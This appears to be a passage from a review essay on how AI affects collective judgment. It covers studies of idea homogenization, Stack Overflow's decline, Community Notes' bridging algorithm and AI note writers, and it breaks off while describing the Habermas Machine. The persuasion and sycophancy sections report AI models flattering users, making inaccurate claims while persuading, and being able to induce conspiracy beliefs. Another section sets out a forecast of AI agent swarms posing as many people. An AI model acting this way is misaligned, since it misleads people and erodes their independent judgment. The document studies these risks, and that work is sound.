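The stories written with AI help were also more similar to one another, partly because writers stayed close to the plots GPT-4 offered. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. As in the ten-dollar game, each writer does better by using GPT-4's help, but readers as a whole get less variety.

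Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, found the same pattern when they reanalyzed brainstorming experiments by Lee and Chung, who had randomly assigned people to work with or without ChatGPT. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to *New in Nature*, a summary from the researchers' own Mack Institute, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared overlapping concepts. HR Dive reports that nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", while every idea from the people without ChatGPT was unique. ChatGPT users produced a narrower set of ideas in all five experiments, most strikingly in the toy task.

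*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found only six comparisons that measured how AI assistance affects the diversity of ideas, with 1,017 participants in total. Pooled, they show that AI assistance lowers diversity by 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). This is a large effect, but six comparisons are too few to show how much it varies between kinds of work.

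### How researchers measure diversity

To compare hundreds of stories, researchers use an *embedding*, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of all the others in its group:

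$$s_i=\cos\left(v_i,\ \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}v_j\right).$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of story $i$ and $n$ is the number of stories. A group with a higher average score is less diverse.

After multiplying similarity scores by 100, Doshi and Hauser found that access to one AI idea raised stories' average similarity to the rest of their group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores vary little. Even stories written without AI had an average similarity of 83 to AI plots that their writers had never seen. These stories' scores for similarity to the rest of the group had a range of only 8.1 points, so AI ideas raised the average by about a tenth of that range.

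The formula can also miss differences that matter. Suppose one group produces two unrelated stories, each written twice, while another produces four different stories, with a similarity of one-third between every pair. Every story in both groups scores 0.45. Averaging the similarity of all pairs, another common measure, gives 0.33 for both groups. But a publisher would get two different stories from the first group and four from the second. Counting unique ideas, as in the toy example, would show the difference, although someone would have to decide when two toys count as the same idea.

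The choice of diversity measure seems to matter little for text that AI writes alone. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared pools of ideas from people with pools from AI systems and found the AI pools less diverse in all 32 comparisons, with similar results on alternative measures. But when people and AI write together, changing the measure can reverse a conclusion about diversity.

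### Who supplies the idea

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, recruited 644 people to write metaphors in English about experiences such as sitting through a boring class or living in a messy room. About half were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 other native languages between them. Each person completed the sentences "It feels like ..." and "This is because ..." for four topics. One group worked alone. A second saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, each with an explanation, before writing. The third wrote their own metaphor first, then saw five AI explanations for it.

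The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the others on the same topic in the same condition. Lower numbers mean more diversity.

| | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors supplied by AI made writing more alike among both native and non-native speakers. When people came up with their own metaphors, their writing stayed about as diverse as without AI. Without AI, non-native speakers' writing was more diverse than native speakers', but this advantage was no longer detectable when AI supplied the metaphors. The evidence that AI removed the advantage is weaker, because a direct test found no significant change in the gap.

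These figures leave out the explanations. When Dong and Yakura embedded each metaphor together with its explanation, similarity rose by 0.028 with AI metaphors and by 0.046 with AI explanations alone, and the difference between the two increases wasn't significant. They conclude that help with explanations alone preserves people's ideas and homogenizes only their expression. This is fair if the metaphor is the idea and the explanation is its wording, but explanations also give reasons, which people exchange when they deliberate. If the members of a town meeting reached their own opinions but all took their arguments from one model, they might lose much of the benefit of talking.

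The incentives favor the more homogenizing method. A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors. AI suggestions raised scores for aptness and explanation by three to four points out of 100 in both groups. Most of the gain in novelty and surprise came from improving the weakest metaphors, and the best ones gained little. A manager who needs one outstanding idea from a large team would gain little from AI metaphors and lose variety.

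Other experiments suggest that the loss of diversity isn't inevitable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) attributes the loss in Doshi and Hauser's experiment to uniform instructions, which produced similar plots for different writers. It extends the experiment with AI personas that offer more varied plots. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became less diverse when the model led the work or made suggestions, but not in a version built around questions. Personas are less promising as a replacement for people. Dong and Yakura had three models imitate each of their writers, using details such as age, education and native language. Every simulated pool was less diverse than every human one.

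The result also depends on what people would see without AI. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants saw ideas from earlier participants, with ChatGPT's ideas mixed in for some of them. Ideas became more diverse in the groups that saw many AI ideas. People who saw only one another's ideas gradually converged, and the AI ideas apparently interrupted this. In Doshi and Hauser's comparison group, writers had no one to copy, so any shared source could only make their work more alike, but many real writers and committees already copy one another.

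All of these experiments measure collections of text. No group used its texts to make a decision, and a story about the sea has no correct answer that a more varied group would be more likely to find. The experiments support one part of the claim that AI damages collective reasoning, namely that AI help often makes people's output more alike. Testing whether groups then make worse decisions requires an experiment that scores the group's decisions.

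### Searching for a hidden word

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with a word game. A group tries to find a hidden word, such as "compass", and each guess gets a score for how close it is in meaning. One player makes ten guesses, the next player sees the best of them and makes ten more, and so on for ten rounds. The researchers ran the game with a different person in each round, one person in all ten rounds, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash in every round, and a random mix of people and Gemini. The study used a batch design with 503 people, 200 games and ten hidden words.

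The mixed groups did best. Their best guess in each round averaged 88 points, compared with 65 for Gemini alone, and groups of people scored between the two. The hidden word itself scores about 202. Combining Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the score to 73, so part of the benefit comes from mixing different players, but people contributed something that a second model didn't.

Gemini's weakness was that it almost always stayed in the same category as the clue it received, even when the clue was poor. People moved to a new category when a clue scored badly and stayed close when it scored well. Gemini did much better in mixed groups than on its own, while individual people scored about the same as in all-human groups. Human guesses seem to have helped the model leave unproductive categories.

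Diversity alone doesn't explain the ranking. People playing alone had the most varied guesses (86% of the words in a game were unique), but they scored lower than groups of people, who repeated themselves more. The mixed groups had 58% unique words and Gemini had 37%. A group needs enough variety to find a promising area and enough agreement to search it, so a fall in diversity can be harmless or even useful. Studies that report only a fall in diversity don't show whether a group has too much variety or too little.

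The advantage of the mixed groups was mostly speed, since all-human groups had caught up by the last two rounds. Variety also carries unusually little risk in this game, because only the best guess moves on and everyone can see from the score which guess that is. In a vote, every bad judgment counts, and voters aren't shown how close each of them is to the truth. Gemini was also a separate player, whereas most people use AI as an adviser. If all ten people in a game had asked Gemini before guessing, the group might have behaved more like the all-Gemini group.

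### When crowds make predictions

Averaging predictions is closer to voting, and human variety was valuable here too. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 13 senior researchers, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models to predict which features of academic papers are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality. The scoring scale runs from −1 for exactly backwards predictions to 1 for perfect ones.

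| | Average person | People pooled | Average model | Models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial inequality | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Gender inequality | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The average model predicted as well as the average person on the first topic and better on the second, but people gained more from pooling because their predictions differed more. This is the same mechanism as in the jury calculation, measured here on real predictions. The pattern also held for crowds of equal size.

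This evidence is limited, though. The pooled human advantage was statistically significant only for racial inequality. On the harder task of predicting how pairs of features combine, the individual models were far better than people on racial inequality, and pooling people's predictions did not overtake them. The study also compares a crowd of people with a crowd of models. People who all consult the same model could do better than either crowd if they keep their own knowledge, or worse if they replace it with the model's.

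### How far one conversation moves people

A group can also go wrong because somebody persuades its members of something false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily AI can change political opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average conversation moved them 9.4 points toward it, relative to a control group. One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

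*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that conversations with AI models changed voters' preferences in real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, more than 2,000 adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, talked to a model that argued for one of them, and rated the candidates again (Scientific American). Across the countries, the models changed preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and a real campaign might not get voters to sit through such a conversation.

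Findings conflict on whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. In the British experiments, talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on American political issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Both studies give little support to the fear that AI will sway voters by tailoring its arguments to each of them. Using personal information added less than one point in the British experiments, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit.

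A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Participants typed messages to a partner for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The experiments on attitudes used ten British policy issues and measured agreement on the same 0–100 scale.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
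|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

None of the 275 people tested was as persuasive as the AI was on average, even though the researchers gave the debaters several advantages. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and earned bonuses for changing minds. For the second attempt, they could also practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

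The AI won mostly because it wrote more text, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Typed debates therefore favor AI, and the result may not carry over to a televised debate or an argument between friends.

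In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. But when 2,782 people from the attitude experiments answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

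For an election, the number of people AI reaches matters more than the size of its effect on each person. If 5% of voters each had one such conversation with AI, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points several months later. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiments didn't test that. If both sides of a campaign used AI, the effects might partly cancel out. The experiments didn't test that either, because each participant heard from only one persuader, arguing one side. Participants also didn't discuss the issue with other voters before giving a final opinion.

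### More claims, less accuracy

A persuasive AI doesn't necessarily make a group reason worse, since its arguments might be good. In the 2025 experiments, the models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. An automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

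Chatbots don't seem to persuade people by lying. Telling one model to make up facts increased its inaccurate claims but did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the 2025 British and election studies, makes a similar point in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model told to produce many facts probably runs out of accurate ones.

In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that their partner had lied. People also felt as strongly that they had learned something from false claims as from true ones. These experiments make it more credible that many people who ask the same model about a policy could pick up the same errors without noticing. However, most of the opinions concerned what people wanted the government to do, so a shift in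 either direction can't be scored as better or worse judgment.

### Correcting false beliefs

Conspiracy theories are easier to score because they make claims about facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. General corrections often fail because they don't address a believer's own reasons, which a model with broad knowledge can answer one by one.

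A 2026 paper by Costello and others, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracies. So whether AI makes a population better or worse informed depends heavily on what its developers and operators tell it to argue. Ordinary use looks less worrying than deliberate persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study by Luettgau and others, in which talking to AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

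Correcting individuals could help a group more than the jury calculation suggests. People who believe the same conspiracy theory share an error, so an AI that persuades some of them to abandon the theory makes the group's errors less alike as well as less common. Neither experiment studied believers after they returned to their families or online communities, where other members might persuade them again.

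### Assistants that take the user's side

Sycophancy creates the opposite risk from persuasion, that people never hear a reason to change their minds. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested this on personal conflicts in two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. People who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than people who got non-sycophantic answers.

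One likely reason is that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. The effect did not depend mainly on who the user was, which suggests that lonely or naive people are not the only ones at risk. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted that AI more and were more inclined to use it again. Training an AI on users' ratings would therefore reward behavior that makes conflicts harder to settle.

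*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that affirms the user's views with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and two of its studies add a third that challenges the user. The neutral AI is a useful baseline because an AI that argues with the user could make people more conciliatory, and the agreeable AI would then look harmful by comparison even if it had no effect of its own. The paper concludes that, over time, sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. If so, people might consult one another less, and groups whose members hold different pieces of information would lose some of the conversations that could bring those pieces together.

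The experiments on sycophancy measure what one person in a conflict feels and intends. A user who is less willing to apologize may sometimes be right not to. For a group, the important outcome is whether both people reach a settlement they can accept. An experiment could measure this by giving both sides of a dispute either sycophantic or neutral assistants and then having the two people negotiate.

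## What deployed platforms show about shared knowledge and judgment

Experiments on AI usually follow people through one short task. Platforms such as Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and X record what millions of people do over several years, including how they react to one another. But researchers did not randomly assign which of those people would use AI, so they have to find something to compare them with, and their conclusions depend on how good that comparison is.

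### The fall of Stack Overflow

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within six months, weekly posts (questions and answers together) on Stack Overflow, the public help site for programmers, fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. Weekly posts had been falling by roughly 7,000 a year since 2016, so ChatGPT can't have caused the whole drop.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated ChatGPT's share of it by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two of them were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, in countries where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT. The other two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. The method, called *difference-in-differences*, fits the equation

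$$\log(\text{posts}_{p,t})=\alpha_p+\lambda_t+\beta D_{p,t}+\varepsilon_{p,t}.$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is how busy site $p$ normally is, $\lambda_t$ is whatever affected all the sites in week $t$, and $\varepsilon_{p,t}$ is the remaining error. $D_{p,t}$ is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ measures how much Stack Overflow's activity changed after the release relative to the other sites.

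Posting on Stack Overflow fell relative to the comparison sites by an average of 15% over the six months, and by about 25% by the end. This is the effect of ChatGPT if Stack Overflow would otherwise have moved in parallel with the other sites, as it roughly had during 2022. Some Russian and Chinese programmers reached ChatGPT anyway, which would have reduced posting on the comparison sites too, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25% as a lower bound.

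The fall since then has been far larger. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts of new questions from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and its counts depend on when someone runs the query. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 1,076 questions for June 2026, while KIberblick's later query returned 1,705. Deletions can't explain that increase because they only lower counts. Monthly figures are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size are small compared with the 99% fall since ChatGPT's release.

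In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) fitted a trend to questions about 30 programming languages in the two years before ChatGPT and extended it three years. By November 2025, questions were about 80% below that trend. The estimate has no comparison sites, and good ones would be hard to find now that China has capable chatbots of its own and chatbots are much better at mathematics. It also depends on where the trend starts. Questions rose during the pandemic in 2020, so a trend that starts late that year slopes steeply downward and predicts a large further fall even without AI. The real effect could therefore be larger than 80%.

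### Which questions disappeared

The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about what Stack Overflow lost. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that beginners and experts alike posted less, and that the votes on posts barely changed. They concluded that ChatGPT was replacing good material as well as beginners' questions. Han and colleagues conclude that easy knowledge declines first while harder knowledge persists. In their sample of Python questions, the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 7%, and the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in popular topics, where AI models had the most text to learn from.

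But these are shares of a collapsing total. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions also fell sharply, from about 16,000 a month when ChatGPT came out to about 2,000 three years later, and basic questions fell even further, from about 37,000 to fewer than 300.

AI is also only one explanation for the fall. Monthly questions had nearly halved between 2014 and ChatGPT's release, and many users blamed moderators who closed questions quickly and treated beginners harshly. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% were closed, ignored or given negative scores without explanation. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) describes AI as an accelerant, not the sole cause.

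Harsh moderation can't explain the timing on its own, though. Despite it, people were still asking more than 100,000 questions a month in 2022, but two years later they were asking fewer than 20,000. Harsh moderation and chatbots probably reinforced each other, since a chatbot never closes a question as a duplicate. A general retreat from online communities doesn't explain the drop well either, because Reddit, where people go more for company, had no comparable decline.

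### Does less posting mean less knowledge?

Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of the knowledge itself. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of developers said they visited less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking harder questions and using the site to check AI answers. AI models learn from the site's archive, so programmers may still be relying on it when they ask a chatbot.

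This is a good reply for old knowledge, since the archive still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, but it is weaker for software released after people stopped posting. If a programmer fixes a bug in a new library with a chatbot's help, the fix stays in a private conversation and the next programmer has to start again. KIberblick describes the same problem inside companies, where five colleagues ask their AI agents the same question and get five slightly different answers.

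Models might make up for the decline in public sharing by learning from documentation and code. AI companies can also learn from their users' conversations, although del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that this knowledge would then belong to the companies. Researchers could test whether models do make up for the decline by comparing how well they answer questions about older and newer software with equally good documentation. None of these studies makes that comparison, so they show that people share less in public but not that programmers know less.

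Some evidence suggests that the remaining answers have changed too. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) divides Stack Overflow's users into consumers and producers of knowledge. After ChatGPT's release, consumers' answers became slightly more similar to AI-generated ones, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Producers' answers barely changed in style. The paper doesn't settle whether consumers' answers got worse or people had come to prefer established contributors.

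Some public sharing has also moved elsewhere. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes newcomers on Reddit who teach one another to run image generators on their own computers, which often involves fixing code and configuring hardware. These discussions add to public knowledge, but they don't replace missing threads on other problems, such as database errors.

### Reading and editing Wikipedia

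The evidence of damage to Wikipedia is much weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on their subjects with articles that didn't. If people were using ChatGPT instead of Wikipedia, activity on the similar articles should have fallen relative to the dissimilar ones. Among articles up to six months old, views and edits of the similar ones hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, while both rose for the dissimilar ones.

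That gap fits the idea that ChatGPT slowed the growth of articles it could replace, but only if those articles would otherwise have grown as well. Another possible reason is that the articles ChatGPT couldn't reproduce include those about events after its training data ended, and recent events attract readers and editors with or without ChatGPT.

*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compares language editions according to whether ChatGPT was available to their readers. Editing changed significantly in Italian and Urdu, where it was available, but also in Farsi, Russian, Uzbek and Vietnamese, where it wasn't. ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused the changes in those four languages, so it is harder to attribute the changes in the other two to it.

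Later figures do show fewer readers. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports that views of some scientific categories fell slightly in the second half of 2024, but does not determine why. According to PPC Land, human visits to Wikipedia have since fallen by 8% in a year, while total visits rose because of automated crawlers.

Search engines that answer questions directly are a plausible cause. PPC Land reports a randomized experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which Google's AI summaries cut clicks to other websites by 39.8% when they appeared. Users didn't rate their searches as any better with the summaries. This is good evidence that AI summaries reduce visits to websites in general, though it isn't specific to Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors come from its readers, so a long decline in visits could eventually reduce editing too.

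### How varied are the answers?

People who ask a chatbot instead of reading the web would lose little if the chatbot passed on the same range of information. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured that range. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models, split the answers into 70 million individual claims and grouped claims that meant the same thing. Their measure of *epistemic diversity* is

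$$D=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims with meaning $i$. It gives the effective number of different claims. With four equally common claims, $D$ is 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, $D$ is only 1.2.

The most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621 on average, while the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, about 19% more. Letting a model consult web pages before answering raised its score considerably. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones. Diversity rose with newer releases between 2022 and 2025 in every model family except Qwen, which is evidence against the view that models are steadily narrowing what people can learn.

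The gains were uneven. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about topics from eight countries outside the United States with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. English Wikipedia was significantly better represented for five countries, and the local-language version for none. Someone who asks in English about another country's history will therefore tend to get the English-language account.

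The measure counts false claims as variety, so a web full of contradictory rumors would score well. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) count only valid answers and still find that leading models often give only a few standard answers when many are valid. The findings are compatible because a model can be more varied than its predecessors and still give a narrow range of answers. Both studies measure what models write. People also draw on other sources, so their beliefs may have converged less than the models' output.

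### The warning about AI swarms

Some people also want to damage public judgment. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that one operator could run a large group of AI agents that pose as different people and adapt to the replies they get. The agents could make it look as if people from opposing camps had independently reached the same view. They could also harass politicians and journalists, or fill the web with text that later AI systems learn from.

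This is a forecast based on what AI can do. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with Africa, distinguishes swarms from older methods more carefully. A swarm has to act at least partly on its own, so accounts that repost prepared messages on a schedule don't qualify, and neither do people who use AI to run many accounts.

According to the paper, coordinated accounts have long worked alongside paid influencers, political consultancies and fake news sites in several African countries. These operations show that there are customers for manipulation, but they can't show how much more damage autonomous agents would do. The persuasion experiments found that AI can change people's opinions in a conversation, but a swarm would first have to get real people's attention. Measuring its effect would mean working out which accounts are fake and what their readers would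 have believed otherwise.

Fake agreement between opposing camps would be especially harmful to platforms that treat such agreement as a sign of quality.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes on X is the most complete working example of software that tries to repair a failure of collective judgment. When a misleading post spreads, a few readers often know what is wrong with it, but most don't. A simple vote on corrections would let the political camp with more voters decide which posts to correct.

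X's Community Notes program began as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to a post, and others rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This is called *bridging*, and the discussion tool Polis identifies a similar kind of agreement.

The software first turns the ratings into numbers, with 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

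$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

The constant $\mu$ is the same for all ratings. The user term $i_u$ is high for people who rate generously, and the note term $i_n$ is high for notes that people like regardless of their viewpoint. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint score by the note's, so it is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

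The software calculates the viewpoint scores without being given anyone's politics, by finding the values that best predict all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. X displays a note when the note's own term, $i_n$, is high enough, and the basic threshold has been 0.4.

Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint score of +1 and 20 have a score of −1. Each rates two notes as helpful or not helpful. The constant is 0.2, every user term is zero, and the example omits the penalty on large values.

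| | Approval from the 80 | Approval from the 20 | Total approvals | Note's viewpoint score | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 72 (90%) | 2 (10%) | 74 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70 | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the equation gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the larger group and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the smaller one, matching the two approval rates. Note A has more approvals than note B, but only note B passes. The formula attributes much of note A's support to the raters' viewpoint, and the note's own term is below the threshold.

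With these approval rates, note A's term would be 0.3 even if its supporters' side outnumbered the other by 99 to 1. This stops the larger side from taking over the program, but it also lets a small side block a correction. Note A's ratings would look the same whether it was partisan spin or an accurate statement about vaccines that one side refuses to accept.

In the real system, the penalty pulls the terms of rarely rated notes toward zero. A note effectively needs at least 10 ratings before X displays it, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

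### What the notes achieve

Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, but the estimates they cite of its effects come from other researchers. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared on a post. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and doubled the odds that their authors would delete them.

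All posts slow down as they age, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of notes. To correct for this, Slaughter and colleagues estimated the normal slowdown from similar posts without a displayed note. But notes are displayed only on posts about which people of different views could agree, and a note on a more divisive post might have less effect.

A note also can't undo the sharing that happened before it appeared. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) that successful human-written notes took a median of 5.9 hours to earn Helpful status. If two-thirds of a post's reposts come before the note, cutting the rest by 46% lowers the total by only about 15%.

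Most notes never appear. Miller and colleagues found that, among human-written notes that had at least 10 ratings or had already received a verdict, only about 10% earned Helpful status, 9% were judged unhelpful, and the rest stayed undecided. The success rate among all human-written notes is lower. Among undecided notes from all writers, 54% have fewer than 10 ratings, so a lack of attention, not disagreement among raters, keeps many of them from appearing. Some notes should not appear, because they are wrong, repeat another note or object to an accurate post.

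### AI note writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed increasing the supply of notes by letting AI write them while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025. Outsiders can run AI writers, but each writer must pass quality tests before people see its notes, and its daily limit depends on how raters receive them. A writer with a net success rate of 10% is allowed 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% is allowed 500.

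The largest is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer. It picks posts that are likely to earn a successful note, partly from users' requests. Versions of the company's Grok model then research and draft the notes, and other models reject weak drafts. Once a note has at least three ratings, the Community Writer can delete it if it looks likely to fail. In June 2026, the Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those that X displayed, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. When it and someone else both proposed notes on the same post, its note came first 60% of the time.

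Miller and colleagues' figures suggest that AI writing has partly replaced human work, although they describe it as an addition. The number of notes earning Helpful status each day rose by 86% between September 2025, before the first AI writer, and September 2026. If the Community Writer's share was still 52%, everyone else wrote about 89 successful notes for every 100 written before AI writers arrived. Some of those 89 came from other AI writers, so people seem to have written at least 11% fewer successful notes than before.

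The calculation combines a share from June with growth measured in September, and volunteers may have lost interest for other reasons. But AI could easily have this effect. On 42% of the posts with a successful note, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write their own. Programmers stopped posting on Stack Overflow for a similar reason, although an AI-written note at least stays public.

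Independent evidence on quality is mixed. In Li and Bakker's field test, 13% of AI-written notes earned Helpful status, compared with 18% of human-written ones, and the AI notes took longer to earn it. But raters judged only 1% of the AI notes unhelpful, compared with 4% of the human ones. The AI tended to submit its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which lowers their chance of earning Helpful status regardless of quality.

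In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and volunteers help revise it through ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) treats it as an open question whether this makes the notes better.

### Agreement and truth

One objection to bridging is that both sides may share a false belief, in which case a note correcting it will fail. The best reply is that Allen and colleagues found 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. This suggests that notes which satisfy both sides are usually right, at least on a subject with good public evidence, but it doesn't show how many accurate notes the system kept hidden.

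Other critics doubt that volunteers can replace professional fact-checkers. Meta has ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and introduced its own version of Community Notes. Research that Miller and colleagues cite finds that volunteers work faster than professionals, but notes on common false claims tend to build on professional fact-checks. If platforms stop paying for these fact-checks, the notes could get worse.

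AI writers add a risk of shared errors, because one company's models now write about half of the notes that X displays. SpaceXAI argues that people still decide which notes appear and that its software is open to inspection. But the company trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful, and a note can seem helpful without being true, just as false claims seemed informative in the persuasion experiments. X's automatic checks help only a little, since they require nearly all of a new AI writer's links to work but don't establish that the linked pages support the notes.

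Allen and colleagues checked the accuracy of X's notes in 2024, before any AI writer joined. X publishes its notes and ratings, so outside fact-checkers could now repeat the check on AI-written and human-written notes that raters approved.

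## Experiments with AI that helps groups deliberate or cooperate

Community Notes finds corrections that opposing camps both accept, but its raters never have to make a decision together. Other researchers have built AI for groups that do, such as people who must agree on a statement or divide some money. Their experiments measure whether the members agree more, whether their answers become more accurate, or whether they end up better off. Greater accuracy or a material gain can show that AI has repaired a failure of collective intelligence, but greater agreement doesn't, because a group can agree on something false or on a bad bargain.

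### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could discuss a question under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A discussion takes about 15 minutes:

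1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
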